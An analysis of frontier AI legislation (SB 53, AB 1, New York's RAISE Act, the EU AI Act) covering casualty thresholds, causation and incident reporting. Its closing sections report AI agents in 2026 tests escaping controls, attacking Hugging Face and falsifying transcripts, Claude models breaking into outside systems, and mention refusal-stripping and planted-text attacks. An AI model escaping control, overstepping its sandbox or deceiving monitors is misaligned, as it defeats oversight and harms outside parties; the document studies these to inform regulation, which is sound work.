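Suppose a fictional company, Northlake, is assessing two models. Model A might help someone release a pathogen, and Model B might help someone carry out a small chemical attack.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack in a year | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 |
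| Casualties if it happens | 100,000 | About 30 |
| Average casualties per year | 50 | 15 |
| Chance of more than 50 casualties | 1 in 2,000 | None |

On these figures, Model B poses no catastrophic risk, even though it has an even chance of helping to injure or kill 30 people within a year. Model A does pose one, provided that 1 in 2,000 is a "material" chance. If "material" refers to probability alone, Northlake could argue that 1 in 2,000 is too low, and then neither model would pose a catastrophic risk.

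Now suppose Northlake's assessors review Model B again and decide that one attack in ten would go worse than planned and cause more than 50 casualties. Model B's chance of passing the threshold becomes 1/2 × 1/10, or 1 in 20. It previously posed no catastrophic risk, and now it is 100 times as likely as Model A to pass the threshold. Its average harm has barely changed, and Model A still does more than three times as much harm on average.

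The inputs to such an estimate are also very uncertain. Northlake might reach its figure for Model A by assuming that 20 people a year will seriously try to release a pathogen and that each, with the model's help, has a 1 in 40,000 chance of success. Testing can inform the estimated chance of success, for example by measuring how far novices get with laboratory tasks when they use the model, but it provides almost no information about how many people will try. If each number could be ten times too high or too low, the true chance could be anywhere between 1 in 20 and 1 in 200,000.

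Compared with that uncertainty, the choice between a threshold of 50 casualties and one of 100 hardly matters for a pathogen, since a successful release would probably exceed both, but it does matter for attacks on the scale of Tokyo, where the number of casualties could fall on either side of the threshold.

A fixed number therefore gives a developer less notice than it seems to. It settles most arguments after a disaster, when people can count the deaths and damage, but not the arguments before one. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations made a related complaint about SB 53, whose whistleblower provisions protected employees' reports of a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the groups called those terms inherently subjective and asked for a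 "brightline threshold" for what employees could report, although the bill's definition of catastrophic risk already contained two numbers.

### Harm that adds up

AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2026 pose a problem for the single-incident condition because their harm can be spread across many small incidents. Suppose AI agents break into 6,000 businesses over the year without human supervision, at an average cost of $400,000 per break-in. The total damage is $2.4 billion, more than twice SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but the average break-in would have to be 2,500 times as costly to reach that threshold on its own.

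The July draft of SB 53 would have covered some of this. It referred to harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so if one gang had run all 6,000 break-ins, prosecutors could have added them together as a scheme. The enacted text keeps only "single incident". The September analysis says that amendments narrowed and refined various definitions but does not explain this change. Halving the casualty figure broadens the definition, while the stricter condition on incidents narrows it. The two changes may have been a compromise, though the committee did not record one.

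The wording could also matter for weapons. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and senators, in two batches about three weeks apart. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, well short of 50, but the FBI put the total damage at more than $1 billion. If a model had given expert help with a similar attack today, the attack's status under SB 53 would depend on whether the two batches were one incident and whether the cost of decontaminating a post office counts as damage to property.

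Insurers and their customers have argued over similar wording for decades. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers went to court over whether two planes hitting two towers made one "occurrence" or two, a difference worth billions of dollars. In 2004 a jury found one occurrence for insurers whose policy form grouped losses from "one series of similar causes". Another jury found two for insurers whose policies had no such definition.

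SB 53 has no such definition either. A lawyer for the state could argue that the 6,000 break-ins had a single cause if every agent had used the same published trick to get past the model's safeguards. But the statute refers to an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, which suggests that each break-in by an agent is a separate incident. This reading seems more natural, and the deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct" supports it.

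If a law totalled all the harm a product played a part in over a year, almost any widely used product would pose a catastrophic risk, and the term would no longer pick out the dangers these laws were written for. Americans reported more than $16 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024. A model that played a part in 7% of those losses would pass $1 billion, and so might a popular email service. The July wording avoided that problem by adding up only connected events, but it would still have missed thousands of unconnected criminals using the same model, which may be the more likely pattern as agents get cheaper. Developers are best placed to see that pattern in their own usage records, but SB 53's definition gives them no reason to look for it.

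### Systemic risk in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to their customers.

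None of this is quantified. The one firm figure in the Act measures the amount of computation used in training, rather than harm. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets that threshold or it is clear that it will.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. The working group's report, as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the Commission may consider the number of weights, the size of the training data, the estimated cost and energy of training, results on capability tests, and reach, for example 10,000 registered business users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model it would not identify from these figures. California has no comparable way to designate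 a model, so SB 53 would not apply to one trained with 8 × 10^25 operations even if it proved excellent at designing pathogens.

A developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, but the Act does not list the risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Developers can sign it as a way of showing that they comply, or they can show this by other means. It names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

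- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes attacks or accidents with these materials easier or more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding weaknesses automatically or by letting attackers hit more targets.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

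Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting from the kinds of harm in the Act. The Code describes features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, such as effects that build on one another, happen quickly or are hard to reverse.

This approach covers several of the cases that SB 53 misses. A campaign that persuades millions of people to refuse a vaccine counts as harmful manipulation, and no one has to prove that it involved theft or murder. The 6,000 break-ins count as cyber offence, because that category concerns what the model enables across all its users. The slow handover of decisions to AI systems might qualify as a loss of control or as harm to society as a whole, since neither requires a single incident.

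The definition suits dangers that grow as models become more capable, but it is a poor fit for ordinary errors by models in important jobs. In the hypothetical blackout from the previous section, a model misreads a faulty sensor and cuts power to a region. That risk is probably not "specific to" high-impact capabilities, because a much simpler program could make the same mistake. The EU mostly handles such errors through separate rules on high-risk uses.

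A standard without numbers gives developers less certainty. Northlake can work out that Model B, with about 30 casualties, falls below SB 53's threshold, but not whether 30 casualties are a "significant impact" on a market of 450 million people, or how many deaths would be. The Code leaves much of this judgment to the developer, which must divide risks into tiers, mostly by what the model can do, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission's AI Office can then disagree with the developer's assessment.

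In practice the two systems may be closer than their definitions suggest. SB 53 also requires large developers to set capability thresholds, because nobody can test directly for 50 deaths. A team that measures how much a model helps a novice grow a virus will run much the same test under California and EU law. But if a model can do only limited damage, SB 53's numbers can settle the question, while a developer under EU law still has to argue about how severe the harm would be.

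### Serious incidents in the EU

The AI Act uses a much lower threshold for harm that has already happened. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
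- serious harm to property or the environment

Developers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Code sets deadlines for doing so, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. Signatories must report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights within five, a death within ten, and the other kinds of serious harm within fifteen.

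A single death is enough, and it does not have to come about in any listed way. If a hospital's assistant, built on a large model, gives a nurse the wrong dose and the patient dies, the incident qualifies. The same death would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because it is 50 casualties short of the threshold and involves none of the model conduct the law lists.

The blackout also qualifies, because people died. Without the deaths, someone would have to decide whether a four-day power cut was "irreversible". The Act also sets no amount for "serious harm to property", so a developer can't be sure whether a $400,000 break-in counts. And "indirectly" could cover a death that occurred after a model gave someone slightly bad advice and that person then made a worse decision.

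An unclear threshold does less harm in incident reporting than in the definition of systemic risk. A developer that reports an incident unnecessarily wastes some time, but one that misjudges a systemic risk may withhold a useful model or release a dangerous one.

### The proposal to count from one

AB 1 would lower California's casualty threshold to the EU's level for incidents. *Is one death from AI too many?* (La, 2026) reports that the bill defines catastrophic risk as one death or serious injury. Other changes would also widen the law. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a supporter's commentary on the bill, says AB 1 lowers the computing threshold to 10^25 operations and treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a catastrophic risk. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says the heaviest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year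 on frontier AI research and development, instead of using SB 53's revenue test.

The bill's supporters argue mainly that AI is advancing quickly. In a CalMatters story republished by Lost Coast Outpost, Bauer-Kahan said that models are improving faster than the state can comfortably protect its people and critical infrastructure. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, said SB 53 had made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe". Wiener, who wrote the law that AB 1 would amend, supports the revision and called the risks "so much more tangible" than in 2024. According to the story, he wants a lower threshold for which companies must write safety plans and report incidents, which could mean a threshold for company size or for the number of deaths.

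These arguments support a stricter law in general, but not a casualty figure of one rather than ten. The incidents that supporters cite do not justify that choice either. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they broke into computer systems, but nobody is reported to have died. A lower casualty figure alone would not have made that attack reportable, which is presumably why AB 1 also rewrites the list of reportable incidents.

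Other safety laws offer a better argument. American aviation rules define an accident as an event that kills or seriously injures anyone or substantially damages the aircraft. Investigators examine accidents that kill far fewer than 50 people because the fault that kills one person in a light aircraft may later bring down an airliner. If an AI agent evades its user's control and one person dies, the state would surely want to know before the same failure happens on a larger scale.

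A threshold of one would also remove most of the aggregation problem for casualties, because each incident would qualify alone and nobody would need to decide whether 60 separate deaths belong together. The problem would remain for money if the $1 billion figure stays, so the 6,000 break-ins would still fall outside the definition unless someone was likely to be hurt. An attack on a hospital might then count even if a far more expensive attack on a chain of warehouses did not.

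Neither La nor Lost Coast Outpost quotes an opponent of the new figure, but the business groups' letter about SB 53 contains the likely objections. The groups called the bill's terms subjective and its $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error. Both complaints would be stronger if the term covered far more cases. Even Mowshowitz, who strongly endorses AB 1, does so expecting legislators to fix its technical issues.

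The main difficulty is again that the number defines what has to be forecast. Suppose a model has 500 million users, and each user has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of setting off an event in which the model evades control and someone dies. The expected number of deaths is half a death a year, and the chance of at least one death is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. A model ten times safer would still have a 5% chance. With a threshold of one death, almost any popular agent could therefore pose a catastrophic risk, largely because so many people use it. Separating dangerous models from safe ones would depend mostly on the undefined word "material".

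The new threshold would correct the mistake of leaving out Northlake's Model B, which has an even chance of helping injure or kill 30 people. But Model B's chance of passing the threshold would be 1 in 2, compared with 1 in 2,000 for Model A, so a developer that ranked its models by that chance would put most of its effort into Model B, even though Model B does less harm on average.

The EU avoids this by asking developers to forecast large-scale harm and, separately, to report individual deaths. California could do the same by putting the threshold of one death in its definition of a reportable incident and leaving a higher figure, or a set of tiers, in its definition of catastrophic risk. The state would then get early warnings, and developers would still have to tell it which of their models might kill thousands.

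## When a model counts as having contributed to a harm

A model rarely causes a disaster by itself. Someone has to plan an attack, buy the materials and carry it out, often with help from textbooks, search engines and ordinary software. Frontier AI laws therefore need a rule for how large a part the model must have played. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered harm that was "caused or materially enabled", while SB 53's test is whether a developer's activity will "materially contribute" to the harm, but none of the three defines the phrase it uses.

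Under SB 53, whether a model contributed to a harm helps determine which risks a developer must assess and which disasters it must report. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, separately determines whether victims can recover money from the developer. Judges would probably still borrow tort law's ideas about causation to interpret the statute.

### But-for cause, substantial factor and proximate cause

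- But-for cause: something without which the harm would not have happened.
- Substantial factor: something that a reasonable person would say contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way, even if it had other causes too.
- Proximate cause: a cause connected closely enough to the harm, usually because the harm was foreseeable, for the law to hold someone responsible.

An attacker's parents are but-for causes of the attack, but nobody would call them its proximate cause. The but-for test can also be too narrow. If two people separately start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough, neither fire is a but-for cause. Courts treat both fires as substantial factors, so neither person can avoid liability by blaming the other.

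"Materially enabled" is close to the but-for test, because enabling someone usually means giving them an ability they lacked. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway.

"Materially contribute" sounds looser, since a person can contribute to something that would have happened anyway. In 1956 Britain's highest court applied a similar idea to a foundry worker who had inhaled harmful dust from two sources. The employer was at fault only for the source that produced less of the dust. The worker still won, because dust from that source had contributed more than negligibly to the disease.

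A California court does not have to follow that case. The state's standard jury instruction on substantial factors includes an optional sentence under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. A judge who interpreted SB 53 the same way would apply a test close to SB 1047's.

### How SB 1047's test changed

Early drafts of SB 1047 covered only harms that a person would find "significantly more difficult to cause" without a "covered model", the bill's term for a model large enough to regulate. In a June 2024 analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that this definition might exclude a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, since the robot's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife.

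The example shows a flaw in the wording. The draft's test was whether a person *could* easily have caused the same harm without the model, while the but-for test is whether the harm *would* have happened without it. The robot's creator could have stabbed people but might never have wanted to. The committee replaced the comparison with language covering harms "caused or enabled" by a model and added an exclusion for public information.

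In August 2024, Senator Wiener amended the phrase to "caused or materially enabled". The amended bill also excluded harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a model had not caused or materially enabled. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, explains the change using the case of a bad actor who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. If that person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not be responsible. Few people could build a frontier model from scratch, so this defence would seldom have succeeded.

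### Information that is already public

Both California texts exclude harm from information that people can already get elsewhere, though their exclusions differ in several ways. Without such an exclusion, a developer might have to treat its model's knowledge of school chemistry as a catastrophic risk.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to get the information | "An ordinary person", reasonably | The public; no test of skill |
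| How closely the public version must match | Not stated | "Substantially similar form" |
| Sources that do not count | Covered models and their derivatives | Any foundation model |

The August amendments added the "ordinary person" wording. Calvin says it was meant to keep the exclusion from covering information that only highly specialised people could reach, such as an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers that helps someone release a bioweapon. A comment quoted in *My takes on SB 1047* points out that a developer could still be liable for public information that an ordinary person could not have found, correcting some supporters who had described the exclusion as covering anything public.

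SB 53 would probably treat the virology example the same way, for a different reason. The papers are public, but the synthesis does not exist anywhere in a similar form. The two laws differ if a specialist journal has already printed the whole method. SB 53 excludes a model's restatement of that article, while SB 1047 would not have excluded it if only a trained virologist could find and follow the article.

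SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 when the facts are easy to find but scattered. Suppose anyone could collect them with 40 simple searches, and a model arranges them into a working plan. SB 1047's exclusion for publicly accessible information arguably applies because an ordinary person could find every fact, but SB 53's probably doesn't because nobody has published the plan.

In 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that information found online may itself have come from an advanced AI. The last row of the table deals with this problem. SB 1047 disregarded only other covered models, so a developer could have pointed to a smaller model that gave the same answer. SB 53 disregards all foundation models, whatever their size. If someone posts a model's answer on a website, neither text makes clear whether the source is the website or the model. The exclusion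 applies only if the source is the website.

Suppose an attacker asks a model how to make a nerve agent, receives the method printed in a university textbook, and kills 80 people. The deaths meet SB 53's threshold and arise from a single incident. It is doubtful that a model gives "expert-level assistance" by only repeating a book, but that question need not be settled because the exclusion for publicly available information applies. The model likely did not contribute under the but-for test either, since the attacker could have used the textbook.

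The result changes if the attacker got stuck and the model worked out what had gone wrong. The textbook explains the method but doesn't diagnose the attacker's mistake, so the exclusion no longer covers all of the model's help. Whether the attack counts may then depend on a few lines in a long conversation. A developer that hosts the model might have a record of them, but one that released the weights probably won't.

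### Other software and the federal government

Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Companies put models into thousands of products, and some of those products will fail for reasons unrelated to the model. If a chemical plant explodes because of a fault in its control program, the developer of a model that wrote the plant's shift reports should not be held responsible.

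SB 1047 excluded harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the *other software's ability* to cause or enable the harm. SB 53 excludes such harm if the model did not materially contribute to the *harm*. Suppose criminals lock a hospital's files with an ordinary hacking program and use a model to write convincing ransom demands. The model did not help the program lock files, so SB 1047's exclusion might apply. But if the demands persuaded the hospital to pay, the model arguably contributed to the financial loss, in which case SB 53's exclusion would not apply.

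SB 53's definition already requires that the developer's activity materially contribute to the harm. Its exclusion refers to the model instead, which makes clear that releasing a model is not enough if the model itself played no real part.

SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", which SB 1047 did not. Anthropic (2024) had asked for a similar exclusion in a letter on SB 1047, so that a company would not be liable for authorised government use of force, and argued that the debate over military and intelligence uses of AI belonged at the federal level. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the exclusion among the changes legislators made to SB 53 to answer its opponents.

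Under this exclusion, a developer need not treat a lawful air strike planned with its model as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not mention state police or foreign governments. It is also unclear whether it covers a model that escapes a military user's control during a lawful operation. The operation is federal activity, but the escape is a malfunction that nobody authorised, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

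The amended RAISE Act copies all three of SB 53's exclusions, as does a bill before the Illinois General Assembly.

### Harm done by another person

In most weapons cases, a human attacker comes between the developer and the victims. In a passage quoted in 2024 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm" and that a developer could not foresee, let alone block, every harmful use.

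Anthropic accepted part of that argument, agreeing in its letter that courts should not blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer cannot realistically prevent it. But AI developers can in principle train a model to refuse. Anthropic therefore proposed that a developer share liability if its safety plan fell short of best practice and the shortfall "materially contributed" to a catastrophe, even if someone else had partly caused it.

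Anthropic's 2024 proposal uses almost the same words as SB 53 but applies them to failings in the developer's safety plan rather than to the model's deployment. If a developer follows an excellent plan and an attacker still gets expert help from the model, the deployment contributed to the harm, but no failing in the plan did. SB 53's definition can cover that case, while the 2024 proposal would not have made the developer liable.

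The original RAISE Act had its own rule for an "intervening human actor". It began from the position that harm inflicted by such a person did not result from the developer's activities. The state could overcome this only by establishing all of the following:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
2. The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
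3. Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct.

The rule mattered mainly for weapons, because the Act's other pathway, serious crime by a model, already required the model to act with no meaningful human intervention.

Read literally, the word "probable" in the rule would have freed developers from responsibility for most of the rare disasters that the Act was written to prevent. For example, Northlake, the invented company from earlier sections, might estimate a 1 in 500 chance that someone will use its model in a mass killing. Such a killing would be foreseeable but hardly probable. A court might have avoided this result by reading "probable" as "natural" or "not far-fetched".

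Suppose Northlake publishes its model's weights, a stranger removes the refusals from a copy and posts it online, and an attacker uses that copy to make a biological weapon that kills 200 people. The attacker inflicted the harm, so the rule applies to the attacker's conduct. Northlake's release was probably a substantial factor, because the stranger removed only the refusals, and the dangerous knowledge came from Northlake's training. Northlake could have kept the weights on its own servers or left the most dangerous material out of the training data, so the attack was arguably preventable. The dispute would be over whether the attack was a probable consequence of the release.

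SB 53 has no such hurdle. Northlake's release materially contributed to the harm if the copy gave the attacker expert help that he needed and could not get elsewhere. The risk was foreseeable if people in the field knew that strangers routinely strip refusals from open-weight models. Northlake's contribution would be smaller if the stranger had also trained the copy on unpublished laboratory data and the attacker had relied on that. It is also unclear whether the law still treats the altered copy as Northlake's frontier model.

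New York's intervening-actor rule lasted about a week. By its own terms, the original Act took effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law, and Governor Hochul signed the amendment that repealed it on March 27. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with a near-copy of SB 53, and that legislators then won back a few stronger provisions. The new text uses "materially contribute" and has no special rule for intervening people. The rule may have been dropped simply because the old text was replaced.

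Removing the word "probable" broadens the definition, since a developer can no longer rely on that qualifier. The practical effect is smaller than it would have been in 2025, because the amendment also removed the ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer may still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" is responsible for a harm, but the provision does not specify when that argument should succeed. The original Act had a similar provision.

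The word "factor" might let a New York developer blame the model's own unpredictable behaviour. California addressed that defence in a separate law, AB 316, which Newsom signed in October 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that the measure stops a defendant from arguing that AI autonomously caused the harm.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism reported in November 2026, the hackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal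 argued that the only new element was the AI tool, which was Binance's own, and that the other steps needed no AI.

| Element of SB 53's definition | Result |
|---|---|
| More than $1 billion in lost property | Met, since "property" includes intangible property |
| Single incident | Probably met, if one operation took the money |
| Frontier model | Depends on the model behind the tool |
| Material contribution | Depends on what the tool gave the hackers |
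| Pathway | Probably not met, because people directed the theft |

The hijacked tool might have been a but-for cause of the theft even if every other step was ordinary hacking. It was one if it gave the hackers access they could not otherwise have obtained, but not if it only saved them a few days.

Even if an AI tool was decisive in causing a harm, how much the model contributed is a separate question, because the tool also includes other software and the permissions its owner has granted. If the hackers could have hijacked an ordinary program with the same permissions in the same way, the model added little, and the exclusion for combined software might apply. The model's contribution would be larger if they exploited a weakness particular to language models, such as the tendency to mistake text planted in a document for an instruction from the user.

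A court might never reach these questions, because the theft does not fit the pathways well. SB 53's crime pathway covers only unsupervised conduct, and people directed this operation over several months. A hijacked tool that follows the wrong person's instructions has not evaded control, just as a stolen model has not, though a lawyer could argue that this tool evaded the control of its user, Binance.

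SB 1047's cyberattack pathway required an attack on critical infrastructure, and a cryptocurrency exchange may not qualify. Its crime pathway was wider than SB 53's, but probably still would not have covered hackers who closely directed the tool. The original RAISE Act's crime pathway would not have applied either, so its rule on intervening people would not have come into play. A loss more than six times SB 53's threshold can therefore fall outside all of these definitions, whatever the model contributed.

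### Marginal risk and many small contributions

The Binance and textbook cases both depend on what the attackers could have done without the model, which is the marginal-risk comparison that California's expert working group recommended. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the same comparison to defend SB 53's pathways. The committee argued that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the user through making a new one.

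The argument for marginal risk is that a law should concentrate on harm it can prevent. If an attacker would have succeeded using information from a library, restricting the model prevents no harm and deprives other people of its benefits.

With Northlake's Model A, from the previous section, each of 20 would-be attackers had a 1 in 40,000 chance of releasing a pathogen in a year, for a combined chance of 1 in 2,000. If each would have had a 1 in 100,000 chance without the model, the combined chance would have been 1 in 5,000, so the model adds 3 in 10,000 to the yearly risk.

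After a successful attack, the same figures give the probability that the attacker needed the model. If p₁ is the chance of success with the model and p₀ the chance without it, that probability is (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, assuming the model never makes anyone less likely to succeed. Here it is 60%, so the model was more likely than not a but-for cause, which meets the usual civil standard of proof. If the chance without the model had been 1 in 50,000, the probability would be 20%. A claim would then probably fail the but-for test, though a court might still find that the model had materially contributed to the harm.

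Whether a model counts as having contributed to a harm depends on what "without the model" means. Suppose ten companies release equally capable models and an attacker uses one of them. That model's developer can argue that the attacker would otherwise have used one of the other nine. All ten developers can make the same argument, so by this measure none of them has added any risk, even if the ten models together have made an attack far more likely.

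A similar problem arises over time. If each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by 15% relative to the one before, every developer can truthfully report a modest increase, but by the tenth release the chance is about four times what it was at the start.

Tort law addresses the first of these problems. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide many courts, gives the example of three people who carelessly lean on a parked car at the same time and together push it off a cliff. Any two of them would have been enough, so no one person was a but-for cause, yet all three are responsible. If a court applied the same reasoning to the ten models, a developer could not avoid responsibility by pointing to its rivals. The analogy is imperfect, because all three people pushed the car, while the attacker used only one of the models.

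Developers can reply that this is unfair to whoever releases last, because withholding a tenth model prevents almost no harm if nine equally dangerous ones are already free to download. That is a good argument about a single release, but it is weaker as a general rule, because each company could justify its release by pointing to the others, and the first to release a dangerous model would set the baseline for everyone else.

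SB 53's public-information exclusion does not cover information available only from foundation models, so a developer cannot invoke it by showing that a rival's model gives the same weapons advice. The statute has no equivalent rule for actions that models take. The developer of an agent that can break into banks could still argue that criminals would have used another company's agent, and a court would have to decide whether "materially contribute" allows that excuse. The Legislature could settle the matter by requiring developers to compare their models with a world without foundation models for every pathway to harm.

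## Loss of control and reportable incidents below the catastrophe threshold

SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk in advance. It uses a different term, "critical safety incident", for events that have already happened, and every frontier developer must report these to California's Office of Emergency Services, regardless of revenue. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the reporting requirement is meant to ensure that "severe or high-risk events" are tracked and addressed promptly.

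In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. Most of these break-ins fell outside the definition, and it is debatable whether even the most serious one fell within it.

### The four categories

Under the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, an event is a critical safety incident if it fits any of these categories:

- Weights: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
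- Catastrophe: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control: loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

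The weights and loss-of-control categories apply only if someone is physically harmed, though a single broken wrist is enough. If an agent escaped its developer's control and took $900 million from a bank's accounts, neither category would apply. The catastrophe category probably wouldn't either, because the loss is below $1 billion.

It is less clear when a catastrophic risk has "materialized". If a model helped someone release a pathogen and ten people had died, a developer could argue that a risk of more than 50 casualties had not yet materialized. A court might instead hold that the risk materialized with the release, which would make the first deaths reportable. In an epidemic, that reading could give the state several more weeks' notice.

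Only the deception category applies before anyone is harmed. It covers a model that edits its activity log to hide the files it copied, if the other conditions hold. A model that openly ignores an order to stop falls outside the category because it has deceived nobody, although most people would call that a loss of control.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline has a gap because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose an agent escapes control in a hospital's network and starts switching off equipment, but staff notice before any patient is hurt. Unless the agent also deceived its developer, the 24-hour duty does not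 begin until someone is injured.

The public would learn little from an incident report, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services publishes only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in January 2027.

### New York's definition and deadlines

The amended RAISE Act uses California's four categories but sets a shorter deadline. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

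The "reasonable belief" wording stops a company from extending its deadline by postponing its conclusion. Suppose engineers at Northlake, the invented developer from earlier sections, find evidence in its logs on Monday morning that one of its agents disabled a factory's safety system and injured a worker. New York's deadline is probably Thursday morning, even if the internal review takes two weeks. In California, Northlake could argue that it did not "discover" the incident until the review confirmed its model's role, and that it had 15 days from then to report.

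New York's original text covered more events. Its definition of a "safety incident" did not require an injury and included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and unauthorised use of a model. The event also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. SB 1047 contained a very similar list. New York dropped its version in March 2026, about four months before an event that would have been a good test of it.

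### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), summarises OpenAI's account of a July 2026 internal test of its models' hacking abilities. According to that account, agents got past the controls separating them from the internet and from one another, then compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. About 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some falsified the transcripts of what they had done. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on July 9, also took part.

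Three of SB 53's categories are easy to rule out on these facts. The weights category requires bodily harm, and none is known, so it does not apply even if the agents reached model weights that other companies store on Hugging Face. The catastrophe category does not apply because there is no sign of 50 casualties or of losses near $1 billion. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the loss-of-control category also requires bodily harm.

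The deception category comes much closer to applying. Falsifying transcripts is a very clear example of deceiving a developer's monitoring. The exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and an agent can hack without faking its records. OpenAI could reply that lowering safeguards and having agents practise breaking through defences encourages them to subvert controls of every kind.

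It is also unclear whether the internal model mainly responsible was a "frontier model". LawAI points out that public data do not confirm whether OpenAI trained it with more than 10^26 operations. If OpenAI did not, the deception category would apply only if the deception was carried out by agents running another model that was above that threshold.

The hardest condition is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents cooperated, escaped, attacked a real company and covered their tracks. The same behaviour aimed at a power company or a chain of hospitals could foreseeably kill more than 50 people, so the incident looks like strong evidence of a higher risk. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at a website for sharing models is little evidence of a risk of mass casualties. It could also argue that the incident revealed an existing risk without increasing it. The second argument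 is weak because reporting is meant to tell the state about risks that people had underestimated, but the word "increased" leaves room for it.

The deception category probably applies if the agents that faked their transcripts were running a frontier model. But a careful lawyer could have advised OpenAI either way.

### The Claude intrusions

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings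 were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

| Category in SB 53 | Hugging Face | The four Claude cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No known injury | No known injury |
| Catastrophe | Far below the threshold | Far below the threshold |
| Loss of control | Control lost, but no known injury | Unclear whether control was lost; no known injury |
| Deception | Arguable | Probably not, since Anthropic found no concealment |

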